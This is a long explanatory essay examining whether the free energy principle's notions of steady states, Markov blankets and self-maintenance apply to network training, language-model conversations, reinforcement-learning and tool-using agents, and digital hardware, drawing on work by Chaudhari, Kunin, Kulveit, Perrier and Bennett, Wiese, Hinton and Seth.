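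Chaudhari and Soatto looked for loops directly by training a small network for 100,000 epochs (passes through the dataset) on images of handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They recorded the weights after every epoch except the first 1,000. The weights moved with slow rhythms and stayed correlated over long periods, which purely random jitter around a minimum would not produce. But the rhythms were not sharp, and weights that were still slowly drifting could have produced a similar record. Chaudhari and Soatto acknowledge that in practice people train deep networks for only a few epochs.

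### Networks that keep moving

The weights of much larger networks keep changing after performance has stopped improving. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, took five standard image-recognition networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained them for ten more epochs. The weights moved at a nearly constant speed, and their squared distance from the starting point grew as a power of the number of training steps.

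In a steady state, the average squared distance between the weights at two moments must level off as the moments get further apart. In the two-weight example, it levels off at 2.67. The networks' distance did not level off within ten epochs, so either their steady state is very wide or they had not reached one. There is some evidence that they at least stayed in one region. From a single estimate, Kunin and colleagues correctly predicted one network's speed under a range of learning rates and batch sizes, which suggests that it remained in the same bowl of the loss. But a network can take extremely long to explore a bowl with millions of nearly flat directions.

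Kunin and colleagues also observed rotation, but it is weak evidence for the principle. Their training method used momentum, meaning that each step carries over part of the previous one, so a complete description of the state includes each weight's velocity. They plotted position against velocity for two directions in the space of weights, and both plots showed a noisy clockwise rotation. A pendulum in warm, still air would show the same thing, even in equilibrium with the air, because its position must increase whenever its velocity is positive. Physicists allow for this by also reversing the velocities when they play a recording backwards. In addition, Kunin and colleagues' theory of deep networks assumes that noise is proportional to curvature, in which case the weights would not circulate without momentum.

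They reject the claim that training converges to closed loops. A path closes only if the frequencies of its rotations have simple ratios, and a real network has many unrelated frequencies.

Itin's experiments test for irreversibility more directly. In a simulation of two coupled groups of weights with unequal noise, the measured circulation matched the theory to within 2%. Itin then trained a small network to imitate another, fixed network. When the noise was nearly proportional to the curvature, the circulation was too small to distinguish from sampling error. When the units responded more abruptly to their input and weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights) was stronger, the circulation was measurable, at about three quarters or more of the predicted size.

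Itin used a different test on image-recognition networks with about 44,000 and 176,000 weights. For each training step, Itin measured the curvature of the loss along the step, at its start and at its end, and took the difference. Reversing the step would change the sign of this difference, so in a reversible steady state it must average zero. Excluding networks in which some units had died, the average was clearly different from zero in 16 of 22 runs.

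The training of these networks was therefore irreversible, but this does not establish a steady state, because a recording of a network that is still learning would also be irreversible. In some of the networks, several measures of curvature were still rising after two million steps (about 5,000 epochs). Itin therefore does not claim that they had fully settled. Itin also notes that nobody has yet directly measured the currents between groups of weights in such networks.

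### Gases, points and entropy production

Other recent work starts from the steady state and asks what form it takes. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, study networks whose output stays the same if one multiplies all the weights by the same number. Under simplifying assumptions, and with the overall size of the weights held fixed, training settles into the distribution that minimizes

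F = U − TS

U is the average training loss, S is the entropy of the distribution of weights, and T depends on the learning rate, the size of the weights and the strength of the noise. If the size of the weights can change, weight decay acts like pressure, and the result has the same form as the ideal gas law.

The derivation assumes equally strong noise in every direction, so this model has no currents and describes an equilibrium. One of its predictions about entropy still held to within about 3% in a real network. Itin attributes this to a symmetry in which multiplying the learning rate by some number and dividing the weight decay by the same number changes only the overall size of the weights. The prediction follows from this symmetry and would hold whether or not the weights circulated. Agreement with a thermodynamic formula is therefore poor evidence about what kind of steady state a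 network has.

Training can also reach a steady state with almost no fluctuation. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks that consist only of matrix multiplications. If the training labels contain no errors, the network can fit every example exactly. Every batch then has a gradient of zero, so the noise disappears and the steady state shrinks to a point, where the weights stop changing. If the labels are noisy, the steady state keeps some width and is close to an equilibrium distribution. This second result doesn't rule out circulation in the full network, because the paper treats each learned feature as a separate one-variable system, and one variable cannot circulate.

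Entropy production is hard even to define for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. From a given set of weights, the next step can lead only to as many places as there are possible batches, and usually no batch leads back. The backward recording then has probability zero, and the entropy production is infinite. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, get round this by adding a little artificial noise, calculating the entropy production, and then letting the noise shrink to zero while rescaling the result. For small steps the answer is proportional to

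(η/4) × (size of the update)²

Three other measures of irreversibility lead to the same formula. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that training tends towards weights where updates are small, which they describe as a preference for low entropy production. The free energy principle uses similar language, but small updates are not the same as low surprisal, and this entropy production is unrelated to the heat the computer gives off.

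They tested the idea on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, which learned to reverse sequences of 16 symbols. After 1,000 steps, they raised or lowered the learning rate by a factor of five. The higher learning rate led to smaller fluctuations in the updates, the opposite of what happened in a simple linear model. Partly for this reason, they warn against treating the learning rate as a temperature, which Huang and Deng, among others, do. Researchers in this field have not settled on how to use terms from physics, so papers that share a term such as "free energy" may not mean the same thing by it.

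### A language model in training

In *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-small, an early language model with 124 million weights, and pictured its loss as a river valley. The valley walls are steep, so the weights quickly settle into a steady jitter across the valley while drifting slowly along the riverbed toward lower loss.

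Liu and colleagues trained the model for 10,000 steps. The learning rate rose for 2,000 steps, stayed constant for 7,000, and then fell for 1,000 to a final value that differed between runs. Over much of the range, the final loss followed a straight line, 3.145 plus 110 times the final learning rate, as it should if the jitter across the valley had settled. From the slope and an estimate of the noise, they calculated that the model had about 5 million steep directions, or 4% of the total. They did not observe these directions one by one, so the number depends on a simplified model of the training method.

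If they are right, about 96% of the directions had no steady state even while the learning rate was constant. The model improved because its weights drifted along those directions, and an engineer has little reason to continue a run once the drift stops. The steep directions lose their steady state when engineers lower the learning rate at the end of training, as they usually do to shrink the jitter. When Liu and colleagues lowered it too far in the available time, the weights could not adjust fast enough, and the final loss was higher than with a gentler reduction.

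### Why a steady state of training is not self-maintenance

Suppose a network did train at a constant learning rate until all its weights circulated in a perfect non-equilibrium steady state. It would have characteristic states, and its weights would return to them after a disturbance, but it would still lack much of what the free energy principle requires.

Under the free energy principle, a system's internal states encode a belief about the states outside its boundary, and free energy scores that belief. The theorems about training instead use a distribution over the network's weights. Chaudhari and Soatto read this distribution as a Bayesian belief about which weights best explain the data, but no single network holds that belief. A training run has only one set of weights at a time, and the distribution describes many runs, or one run over a long period. The weights may plausibly come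 to reflect the world that produced the data, but showing this in the principle's sense would require identifying a boundary and a reliable relation between the states on either side of it. None of these studies tested for either.

The steady state also depends on the engineer's settings as much as on the network. In the two-weight example, halving the learning rate halves every entry of Σ. If new data moved the first weight's minimum from 0 to 5, the weight would cover 95% of the distance in three units of time, then hover around 5 as steadily as it had around 0. The glass of water in the earlier example also follows changes in the temperature of its bath, but a healthy human body stays close to 37 °C in a warmer room.

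Organisms depend on outside supplies such as food and air, as the weights depend on batches of data. But an animal's own activity helps it obtain food, and it dies if it stops eating. In ordinary training, the weights don't affect whether the next batch arrives. A program supplies it on schedule, whether the network is learning well or has failed completely.

When training ends, the engineer freezes the weights, and the pull and the jostling stop. If someone then changed the first weight from 0 to 5, the model might work worse, but the weight would stay at 5. The model people use therefore lacks even the kind of recovery its weights had during training.

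### When a policy changes its own data

In reinforcement learning, the weights do affect the next batch. They determine how the agent acts, and its actions determine the situations and rewards that become its next training data. (Something similar happens more slowly when text written by a deployed language model ends up in a later model's training data.) This loop makes a reinforcement-learning agent a better candidate for having active states. It also makes a steady state harder to guarantee, because both the pull and the noise change with the agent's behaviour.

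An agent's behaviour can look settled while its weights are still changing. For example, an agent might have a single weight w and choose between two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 1 and lever B gives none. The agent pulls A with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and a basic learning rule raises w by an average of p(1 − p) per unit of time. This rate is 0.25 at w = 0 and less than 0.007 at w = 5, when the agent hardly ever tries lever B. But w keeps rising forever, more and more slowly, because nothing lowers it, so it has no steady-state distribution.

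Engineers often add a bonus for varied behaviour, which keeps w from growing without limit. If the bonus is α times the entropy of the agent's choices, the best value of w is 1/α. With α = 0.5, w settles around 2 and the agent pulls lever A about 88% of the time. Maximizing reward plus this bonus is mathematically equivalent to minimizing a free energy in which negative reward takes the place of energy. This free energy is different from the earlier ones because it is defined over actions, and the engineer's choice of α determines where its minimum is.

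A reinforcement-learning agent can also learn behaviour that looks much more like self-maintenance. If a simulated robot earns reward only while it is upright, it may learn to recover from a push. It keeps the posture of its simulated body within bounds, while the training program maintains the weights. If the engineer rewarded it for lying on the floor instead, it would learn to fall over under the same learning rule.

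## Where the boundary of a model or agent would lie

To test an AI system for a Markov blanket, researchers must first assign each of its variables to one of four groups: internal, sensory, active or external. The table shows a natural assignment for each of four kinds of system. Other assignments are possible, and they differ widely for an agent with files and tools.

| System | Internal | Sensory | Active | External |
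|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of a language model | Intermediate numbers in the network | Input text | The next piece of text | Whatever wrote the input or uses the output |
| A conversation | Intermediate numbers kept from earlier text | The user's messages | The model's replies | The user and the rest of the world |
| A reinforcement-learning agent | The policy and any memory | Observations, plus rewards during training | Actions | The game, simulation or robot body |
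| An agent with a scaffold | Current text, memory files, settings | Tool results, incoming messages | Tool calls, outgoing messages | Databases, websites, people |

### One run of a language model

A single run of the network produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and separate code then picks one, usually with some randomness. The outside world can affect the network's intermediate numbers only through the input text. This boundary follows from how the program works, but it isn't very interesting, since a pocket calculator has one too, with its keys as sensory states and its display as active states.

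The weights are harder to place because they contain information about the world that did not come from the current prompt. If the capital of Australia were Sydney, a model trained on that world's texts would have different weights, but the prompt "The capital of Australia is" would be the same. Across such possible worlds, the weights would vary with the facts even though the prompt stayed fixed. The prompt alone would therefore not be a blanket, and the boundary would have to include the training data as well. Treating the frozen weights as constants avoids this problem, since a constant cannot be correlated with anything, but the description then leaves out the model's knowledge of the world.

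A server can run the same network on thousands of prompts at once, and each run has its own intermediate values. A run lasts a fraction of a second. Afterward only its output and the weights remain, so the server can repeat the run but can't resume it.

### A conversation

In an online comment, Alec Tschantz proposed treating the context window, the text a model can take in at once, as the model's sensory interface. The environment would then be anything else that writes to that window, such as a user. Tschantz added that a language model writes directly into what it observes, whereas actions normally change the environment, which then produces new observations.

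Under the free energy principle, internal states cannot directly influence sensory states. The table avoids breaking this rule by counting only the user's words as sensory and the model's own words as active. Active states may influence internal states directly and sensory states indirectly, as when the model asks a question and the user answers. Chat programs mark who wrote each turn, but both kinds of text enter the network through the same channel. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, compare this to a psychiatric condition called delusion of control, in which people cannot distinguish their own actions from external influences.

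The internal states that last from one token to the next are in the key–value cache, which Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe in *Where is the Mind?*. For every token, each attention layer computes keys, which act as an index, and values, which hold the content. The server stores these pairs for later tokens to use. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the prediction at token 101 uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers.

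A server can delete this cache and recompute it from the text, so the cache adds no information about the user once the full transcript is known. The full transcript is therefore a blanket, but the latest message alone is not. Suppose a user is equally likely to be planning a trip to Rome or to Oslo, names the city in the first message, and later writes only "Go on". The latest message does not reveal the city, but the cache still matches the user's plan. The remaining dependence between inside and outside is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, given only that message, and zero given the whole transcript. The one-way chain also failed because its inside kept a trace of the boundary's past. Whether a conversation has a boundary at a given moment thus depends on how much text the modeller counts as its present sensory state, which the software does not determine.

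Philosophers disagree about whether anything lasts through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin report that Jonathan Birch thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one run to the next. Birch considers this too little for a lasting subject and calls the impression of one a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that the cache carries much richer information than the transcript. Birch seems right on the narrower statistical question, because the transcript and the weights together determine the cache. But Beckmann and Butlin's reply does identify a real mechanism, since later runs use the cached intermediate results of earlier ones instead of starting again from the words.

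A conversation's boundary also doesn't match that of any machine. One message may go to a server in New York and the next to one in Texas, while a single processor handles many conversations in parallel. Someone can copy a transcript into two windows and continue it differently in each. A company can switch models halfway through a conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers would count that conversation as one continuing "thread", whereas Beckmann and Butlin's argument supports counting each model as a new individual. When nobody is typing, the text and perhaps the cache remain, but neither changes.

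### A reinforcement-learning agent

*From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) writes an agent's blanket as b = (u, y), where u is action and y is perception. A reinforcement-learning program already has both variables, since at each step the environment passes an observation to the policy and the policy returns an action.

The programmer decides what goes on each side of the boundary. A walking robot's joints, motors and battery usually count as environment, because the policy receives readings from them and sends them commands, whereas a biologist would count a dog's legs as part of the dog. The wiring of a physical robot limits where the boundary can go, but a simulation has no such limit, because both sides are numbers in the memory of one computer.

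Naming the two channels does not guarantee that they are the only connection between inside and outside. If a single random number generator supplies both the agent's exploratory moves and the simulated weather, inside and outside share a source of noise that never passes through an observation. During training, rewards also affect the weights, so they have to count as sensory. Many training programs run dozens of copies of a game at once and use all the results to update one set of weights. The inside then has either dozens of separate boundaries or one boundary with dozens of disconnected parts.

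When such a program stops, a simulated environment usually stops with it. If the programmer saves everything, including the state of the random number generator, the program can resume a month later with exactly the step it would have taken. If a programmer let the simulator write directly into the policy's memory, the boundary would be gone, but the program would keep running and might even play better. A policy therefore doesn't fit the 2025 paper's warning that an agent without a Markov blanket "would dissolve into the environment", which the paper equates with maximum entropy and death.

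### An agent with files, tools and a timer

Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, describe the state of a scaffold by four things: the current context, the stored memory, a set of on–off settings, and the documents it has retrieved. It changes through four operations, which they call infer, retrieve, store and tool. An agent that orders stock for a bookshop could use them like this:

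1. At 8:00 on Tuesday a timer starts the program. The scaffold puts the standing instructions into an empty context: keep five atlases in stock, and spend at most $200 a day.
2. Retrieve: the scaffold searches the memory files and adds an earlier note that atlases now cost $30.
3. Infer: the network processes the context and outputs a request to check the stock.
4. Tool: the scaffold queries the shop's database and adds the result, two atlases, to the context.
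5. Infer: the network outputs an order for three more.
6. Tool: the scaffold emails the order to the supplier.
7. Store: the scaffold saves a note that it ordered three atlases on Tuesday.
8. The program ends.

The parcel arrives on Thursday, and on Friday the database shows five atlases. The agent has now received information about the result of its action, but the network's weights have not changed.

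According to the table, the database result is sensory, the email is active, and the context and notes are internal. Developers draw the boundary in several other places, and their choice determines whether the note about the price is inside or outside. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, puts the boundary at the point where the model generates text. Tools, context management and the code that decides what happens next are all part of the environment, and the note would be too. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) counts file systems as external but retrieved knowledge as internal, so the note would move inside at step 2. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defines the environment as whatever the agent cannot modify. The agent can rewrite the note, so the note would be inside from the start. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025)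 treats changing a shared memory as acting on the environment, so giving a second agent access to the file would move the note outside.

These definitions suit particular engineering purposes. None requires the inside and outside to be statistically independent given the boundary, and the widest definition would often fail that test. If a shop assistant opens the memory file and corrects the price, something external has changed an internal state without acting through the sensory states. One could count the file as part of the boundary, with the shop assistant's lines as sensory states and the agent's lines as active states, but that becomes rather contrived once both edit the same line.

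Copies and restarts also cause practical trouble. If the program crashes between steps 6 and 7, the agent has sent the order but not recorded it. On Wednesday the stock is still two, so the agent may order another three. If someone copies the agent's folder to a second computer and both timers go off, the supplier receives two orders from agents with identical memories. Overnight, the agent consists of some files and an entry in the operating system's list of timers. Deleting that entry would stop the agent without changing anything in its folder.

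Xie (2026), in *Dalek*, describes a similar problem for agents that write their own code. The file system, the loading program or the operator usually determines whether new code becomes part of the agent, survives a restart or passes to a copy. Xie built a machine with a declared boundary, which assigns every mechanism that affects a claimed property either to the machine or to a host that supplies execution, storage and networking. A text description specifies the machine's parts, a ledger records its history, and copies inherit the description, so restarting and copying become operations of the machine itself. But the boundary covers only changes to the machine's organization. A component can still access a file or website directly while it runs, and the ledger does not record this access. Because information can cross by such routes, a boundary of this kind need not be a Markov blanket.

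### Whether it remains the same agent

Perrier and Bennett ask what it would mean for a scaffolded agent to keep one identity over time. The language model at its core retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to reconstruct the agent's name, role, goals and rules from stored text each time. They break an identity down into such ingredients and check which ones can affect the next output. (Their formal definition counts a memory as active whenever the store contains it. Their example also requires the scaffold to have retrieved it, which fits their argument better.)

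They then distinguish weak persistence, the share of time windows in which every ingredient is active at some point, from strong persistence, the share in which all of them are active at the same step. Suppose the bookshop's spending limit is in a separate document that the scaffold retrieves only for some steps. Over ten mornings, the stock target and the limit both appear in the context every morning, but they appear at the same step on only six. Weak persistence is then 1 and strong persistence is 0.6. If someone asked the agent about each rule separately, it could answer correctly every day, yet on four mornings it would place its order with one of the rules missing from its context.

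Even the strong score can be too high, because it counts a morning as a success if the rules were active together at any step, even one where the agent only checked the stock. For a spending limit, the window would have to cover only the step where the agent places the order. Perrier and Bennett say that safety rules need to be active together at the time of action, but they leave measuring the scores across different kinds of agent to future work.

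Another of their measures, recovery, compares an agent's distance from its intended identity before and after corrections. If an agent has lost two of four ingredients and a correction restores one, the distance falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and recovery is about 0.5. The result is the same whether the agent found the missing ingredient or a programmer put it back, so a high score would not be evidence of self-maintenance.

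These scores measure whether an agent keeps the same features, which a perfect copy would also have. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) distinguishes a functional self from the number of systems that realize it, so the two bookshop agents could share one functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern. The count also depends on where the boundary lies. *models differ in identity propensities*, which reports experiments on the identities that models adopt, lists six possible boundaries: one instance, the weights, all running instances together, a family of successive versions, a character, and the whole scaffolded system. The free energy principle does not determine which boundary to use, so a modeller would have to select one and then test it.

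### Outputs that return as training data

Kulveit and colleagues used one of the widest boundaries, which includes successive versions of a model. In their account, training text is the sensory input and the model's outputs are the active states. They list four ways outputs affect the world: people publish them on web pages, users carry out plans from a chatbot, other software takes the outputs as input, and people pick up ideas from them. Some of the resulting changes end up in text on the internet, which may become training data.

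Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the passivity of language models is a matter of degree. They found that the models mainly lacked a fast loop from action back to perception. When a person moves a hand, what they see changes at once. But in 2023, developers trained a new generation of a model only about once a year, and most effects of the old model's outputs never reached the new model's training.

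Some faster loops did exist. A model could take in earlier parts of a conversation or the results of a web search, and some training methods rewarded it for its actions. But a deployed model's actions in the world did not change its weights. In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan suggested that a model already closes the loop when it produces a token and then takes it in as input. Kulveit largely agreed, but compared this to a short-term memory that never gets stored.

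The 2023 paper predicted that the loop would close in three ways, from loosest to tightest: later models would train on published outputs, developers would fine-tune models on conversations with users, and models would eventually learn continuously while in use. It predicted that models would then become more agentic and more self-aware. The paper compares a model without the loop to a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. That person could find themselves on the screens by waving a hand.

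The paper also predicted that models would learn to change the world to match their predictions. This is the most speculative part. In ordinary training on text, the dataset is complete before the run begins, so training cannot reward a network for influencing it. Any pressure to influence the data would have to build up over several generations of models or come from continuous learning. If a chatbot made some phrase popular, for example, later datasets would contain the phrase more often, and the next model would predict it more easily. This feedback loop could occur even if nothing in the model aimed to spread the phrase.

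### Whether passive learning is different in kind

*Generating meaning* (2024), by Pezzulo, Friston and three others, argues that the difference between organisms and generative AI is more fundamental than a slow loop. An organism's model of the world has to control the actions that keep the organism alive, and those actions constantly test the model. *Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025) adds that an eye movement usually comes before what the eye sees, and that even simple animals use signals about their own movements to distinguish the effects they cause from outside events. Hunger and other bodily sensations teach an animal what matters to it. A language model in training, by contrast, cannot choose what to read or ignore.

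Acting helps a learner distinguish causation from correlation. A learner that only watches may notice that open umbrellas and wet streets go together, but one that can open an umbrella on a dry day will find that the street stays dry. Text also contains reports of experiments, though, so a passive learner can acquire many causal facts second-hand. Pezzulo and colleagues allow that with enough varied data, agency may be unnecessary for learning good representations. They also don't think interactive learning requires a body, and give the example of a digital sports coach that learns from experience which advice helps.

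Their argument combines a claim about who selects the data with one about what is at stake for the learner. Developers can remove the difference in who selects the data by letting models act during training, but the difference in what is at stake would remain. For example, the bookshop agent's loop keeps atlases on the shelf, but the agent's files are unharmed if the atlases run out.

The philosophy article *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. It agrees that language models do not operate under the free energy principle, because they lack a direct connection to the world and their active inference is incomplete. But it argues that they can have a partial model of the world without that connection, just as a person who is asleep still has a model of the world and can talk sensibly about it after waking. Humans built their models by acting,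 and a network can copy part of them from what humans wrote. The copy has gaps, since someone can learn from a conversation that it is raining but not how to ride a bicycle.

If this is right, evidence that a language model represents the world well is not evidence that it fits the free energy principle. However, some of the article's evidence is weak. It cites a test in which language models predicted the results of neuroscience studies with 81.4% accuracy, against 63.4% for human experts, and treats this as a sign of a human-like model. The 18-point gap could just as easily be a sign that the models work differently from humans.

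The article also objects that language models predict their own output, while a system that follows the free energy principle predicts its input. This is only partly true. In pretraining, a network learns to predict every next token, whoever wrote it, so it can assign a probability to each token of a user's message. Chat programs normally don't use those probabilities, and a bad prediction of the user's message does not change the weights.

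### How far the loop had closed by 2026

Within a task, the loop between an agent's actions and its inputs has closed. An agent with tools can run a program, receive the error message and try again within seconds. Memory files can extend this over days, as in the bookshop. In these cases the agent's context and files change while its weights stay frozen.

Some training now has the same structure. The MiniMax report describes the interaction between model and environment as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. An episode is a sequence of situations and model outputs, with the tools and scaffold responding to the outputs. Reinforcement learning uses the results of these episodes to adjust the weights that produced the actions. This makes it less accurate to describe language models as passive learners, although developers still choose the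 tasks and rewards. The 2023 forecast was about learning from what a model does after its release, so this training does not fulfill it.

There were early signs of the loosest of the three forecast loops. In the 2024 interview with Filan, Kulveit said that other companies' language models often mistook themselves for ChatGPT. This was probably because the internet contained so much text about ChatGPT and so many conversations with it. But people wrote much of that text, so the confusion does not show how much ChatGPT's own outputs contributed. It is also an odd kind of self-recognition, since one company's product had influenced another's. Developers now deliberately use existing models to write training data for new ones. This route is more direct, but the developers control it.

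OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, also train on chats from consumer accounts if the users' settings allow it. The company first selects and filters the chats and mixes them with many other people's. One user's reply therefore has very little influence on the weights, and that influence comes only in a later version of the model.

Continuous learning, the tightest of the three, is the furthest from being achieved. The philosophy article, from June 2026, notes that a system under the free energy principle should update its model as it interacts with people, and that language models do not appear to do this "on a large scale". A typical bookshop agent could run every morning for a year without its weights changing. Everything it had learned would be in its notes, where the shop assistant could read, correct or delete it.

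## The argument from computer hardware

The boundary of the bookshop agent ran between pieces of software and data. The computer that runs the agent is a physical object with its own parts and surroundings, and the software's boundary need not correspond to anything in the machine. The philosopher Wanja Wiese uses this possible mismatch to argue that an ordinary computer can simulate a system that minimizes free energy without being one.

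### Four conditions

Wiese (2024), in *Artificial consciousness*, asks what conscious organisms have, if the free energy principle applies to them, that a computer running the same computations would lack. The paper proposes four conditions:

- Implementation: the system's hardware strongly constrains its computations.
- Energy: the system computes cheaply compared with current computers.
- Causal flow: the physical parts that do the computing act on one another in the same pattern as the inside, boundary and outside that the computation describes.
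- Existence: the system keeps itself in existence partly by performing these computations.

Although Wiese's subject is consciousness, the conditions also describe how a self-organizing system might differ from a simulation of one. Wiese illustrates the implementation condition with a chord played on a guitar, whose body shapes the sound, and on a software synthesizer, which can imitate many instruments on the same machine. The energy condition follows from treating an organism's physics as inference, because the inference then needs no energy beyond what keeps the organism alive.

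Wiese doubts that consciousness requires either of these. Every computer's hardware limits what it can do efficiently, and it is hard to see why an inefficient machine could not be conscious. Persistence doesn't seem to require them either, since an inefficient organism can survive if it has plenty of food.

### Mortal computation

The implementation condition draws on a distinction made by Geoffrey Hinton. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing, but they can run exactly the same model on different hardware. Hinton (2023) writes in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that this "makes the model immortal". If a server burns down, another server with a copy of the weights gives the same answers. The alternative is low-power analog hardware, where each device learns to exploit its own irregularities. One device's weights would be useless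 on another, so what a device has learned is lost when it breaks. Hinton calls this mortal computation.

Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, defines a computation as immortal if one can build it from a fixed set of reference operations, such as a processor's instruction set. Any device with those operations can run it. Kleiner also finds two possible meanings of "mortal" in Hinton's work. A computation might be mortal only because nobody knows all the physical details of its device, in which case someone who measured them could in principle copy the computation, or it might use physical properties that go beyond what a standard digital computation can do.

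Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, argue that intelligent behaviour is inseparable from persisting in an environment that could end it, and that AI research may need computation that is lost when its hardware fails. But a computation can depend on its hardware in this way without anything in the system acting to preserve it. For example, a song recorded on only one wax cylinder is lost when the cylinder breaks, yet the cylinder does nothing to protect itself.

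*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, describes a real case of computation tied to its hardware. Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components lay in relation to the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. The temperature-dependent circuits did nothing to keep the room at the temperature they needed. Immortal software, meanwhile, can persist extremely well because people copy it.

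### Inside, boundary and outside in one memory

Most computers have a von Neumann architecture, in which a memory holds both data and instructions and a separate processor does the calculating. Suppose such a computer simulates the earlier chain with influences in both directions, where a boundary b links an outside η to an inside μ. The three values are numbers at three memory addresses, and the computer updates μ like this:

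1. The processor copies μ and b from memory.
2. It calculates how far b and the noise push μ in one short time step.
3. It writes the new μ back to memory.

The processor then does the same for b and η. The memory cells that hold μ never act directly on those that hold b, because every influence passes through the processor, which also handles η. A living cell's membrane, by contrast, physically touches both the interior and the surroundings. Wiese concludes that the computer fails the causal-flow condition. Adding memory inside the processor doesn't change this, because other parts of the processor still mediate between the stored values. The graphics processors that run most language models do many calculations in parallel, but they also fetch stored numbers and write back results.

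Wiese and Friston (2021) argue in *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle* that a boundary has to follow from the dynamics of the physical system. This is their answer to the objection that the computer must have some physical states that encode the simulated system's beliefs, so we could call those states internal and look for the boundary around them. A computer can simulate a vast range of systems, and its own boundary does not change to match each one. This is a good reason not to identify the whole computer with the simulated system, but someone could still identify the running program with it.

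The disagreement then depends on the level of description. An observer who recorded the three numbers once after each complete update would find almost the same variances and covariances as in the original chain. The number b would be a Markov blanket, apart from an error that shrinks with the time step. An observer who also recorded the processor at every clock cycle would find that everything passes through the processor. Both descriptions are correct. Brains raise a similar problem. Neurons usually affect one another through molecules that cross the gap between them, so whether one neuron acts "directly" on another also depends on which variables the description includes. Wiese and Friston describe the brain coarsely too, since in their account average states, such as the average activity of a group of neurons, encode beliefs.

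Chalmers defends describing a computer at the level of its program in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2011). He argues that a computation can specify a general pattern of causal organization, and that minds depend on such patterns. On this view, a computer running the right program actually has that organization. Harnad replies in *The causal topography of cognition* (2012) that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it.

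Seth's discussion of levels gives Chalmers some support, although Seth is sceptical of Chalmers' conclusion. Engineers design computers so that the values in a program determine what it does next, as far as anything can, and knowing more about the electrons adds nothing. That makes the program a reasonable level at which to talk about causes. Seth argues that brains may lack this clean separation between levels.

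So the causal-flow condition shows that the inside, boundary and outside are not separate physical parts of the machine, but not that a program lacks the causal pattern of the system it simulates. Wiese uses a thought experiment to explain why this might matter. Someone could unplug a brain made of silicon neurons from simulated senses and connect it to a robot. If one ordinary computer simulates both the brain and its surroundings, there is no separate brain to unplug, so someone would have to copy the program into the robot's computer. Wiese admits to having no decisive argument that copying is not enough.

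Wiese's example also differs from an AI agent. In the simulation, the numbers that encode beliefs never interact with the real things those beliefs are about. The bookshop agent's notes, by contrast, describe real atlases, and its emails cause more of them to arrive. In both cases the processor mediates between stored values, but the agent's outside world is real rather than another set of stored values.

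### Whether the machine depends on what it computes

The existence condition is closer to the strong reading of the principle. According to Wiese, an organism exists partly because of the computations that its physical processes perform, which are necessary but not sufficient for its survival. A computer's memory chips do not depend on the calculations they take part in for their existence. If a virtual animal starves, the computer simulating it keeps running. Wiese leaves open whether consciousness requires the existence condition, which he says may be too strong and does not try to justify.

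Computers resist disorder in some ways. Seth points out that digital computing needs continual error correction to keep ones as ones and zeros as zeros. If a stray particle flips a stored bit, error-correcting memory can flip it back, so at this small scale the machine restores a characteristic state. But the correction works the same way whether the stored bits encode a correct answer or a nonsensical one.

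Wiese and Friston make a similar point about a digital assistant, which would continue to exist even if it answered every question with nonsense. In practice, the company would probably withdraw it, so its existence would depend on its answers, but only through the company's decision.

An agent that pays for its own computing is a harder case. Suppose it must earn the rent for its server, and the hosting company deletes it when the money runs out. Its existence then depends on its work, but that alone does not make it self-maintaining, just as a calculator would not become self-maintaining if a device smashed it after its first wrong sum. Unlike the calculator's arithmetic, the agent's work obtains something it needs to keep running, much as foraging does for an animal. If nobody else tops up its account, the agent plausibly meets the existence condition as a piece of software. The server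 does not, since the hosting company can rent it to another customer.

### Seth's case from self-production

Seth argues that consciousness depends on being alive, partly because of how living things persist. A cell continually regenerates its own components and the boundary around them, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. Neither a car factory nor a computer produces itself. Seth also cites evidence that some neuronal firing prevents damaging oxygen compounds from building up. If so, signalling helps keep a neuron intact. In a computer, by contrast, engineers separate calculation from the machine's upkeep as far as they can.

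Seth connects self-production to the free energy principle by suggesting that the free energy involved in metabolism and the free energy involved in perception are in some physical sense the same thing. Friston and colleagues explicitly distinguish variational free energy from the thermodynamic kind, and Seth acknowledges that researchers still debate what the equivalence means. One result in its favour is Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Ororbia and Friston also cite work according to which the two free energies have the same minima. But two quantities can have the same minima without being the same, and Landauer's limit applies to laptops as well as bacteria. The physics therefore doesn't make inference a form of self-production. The evidence about cells is stronger and doesn't depend on the free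 energy principle.

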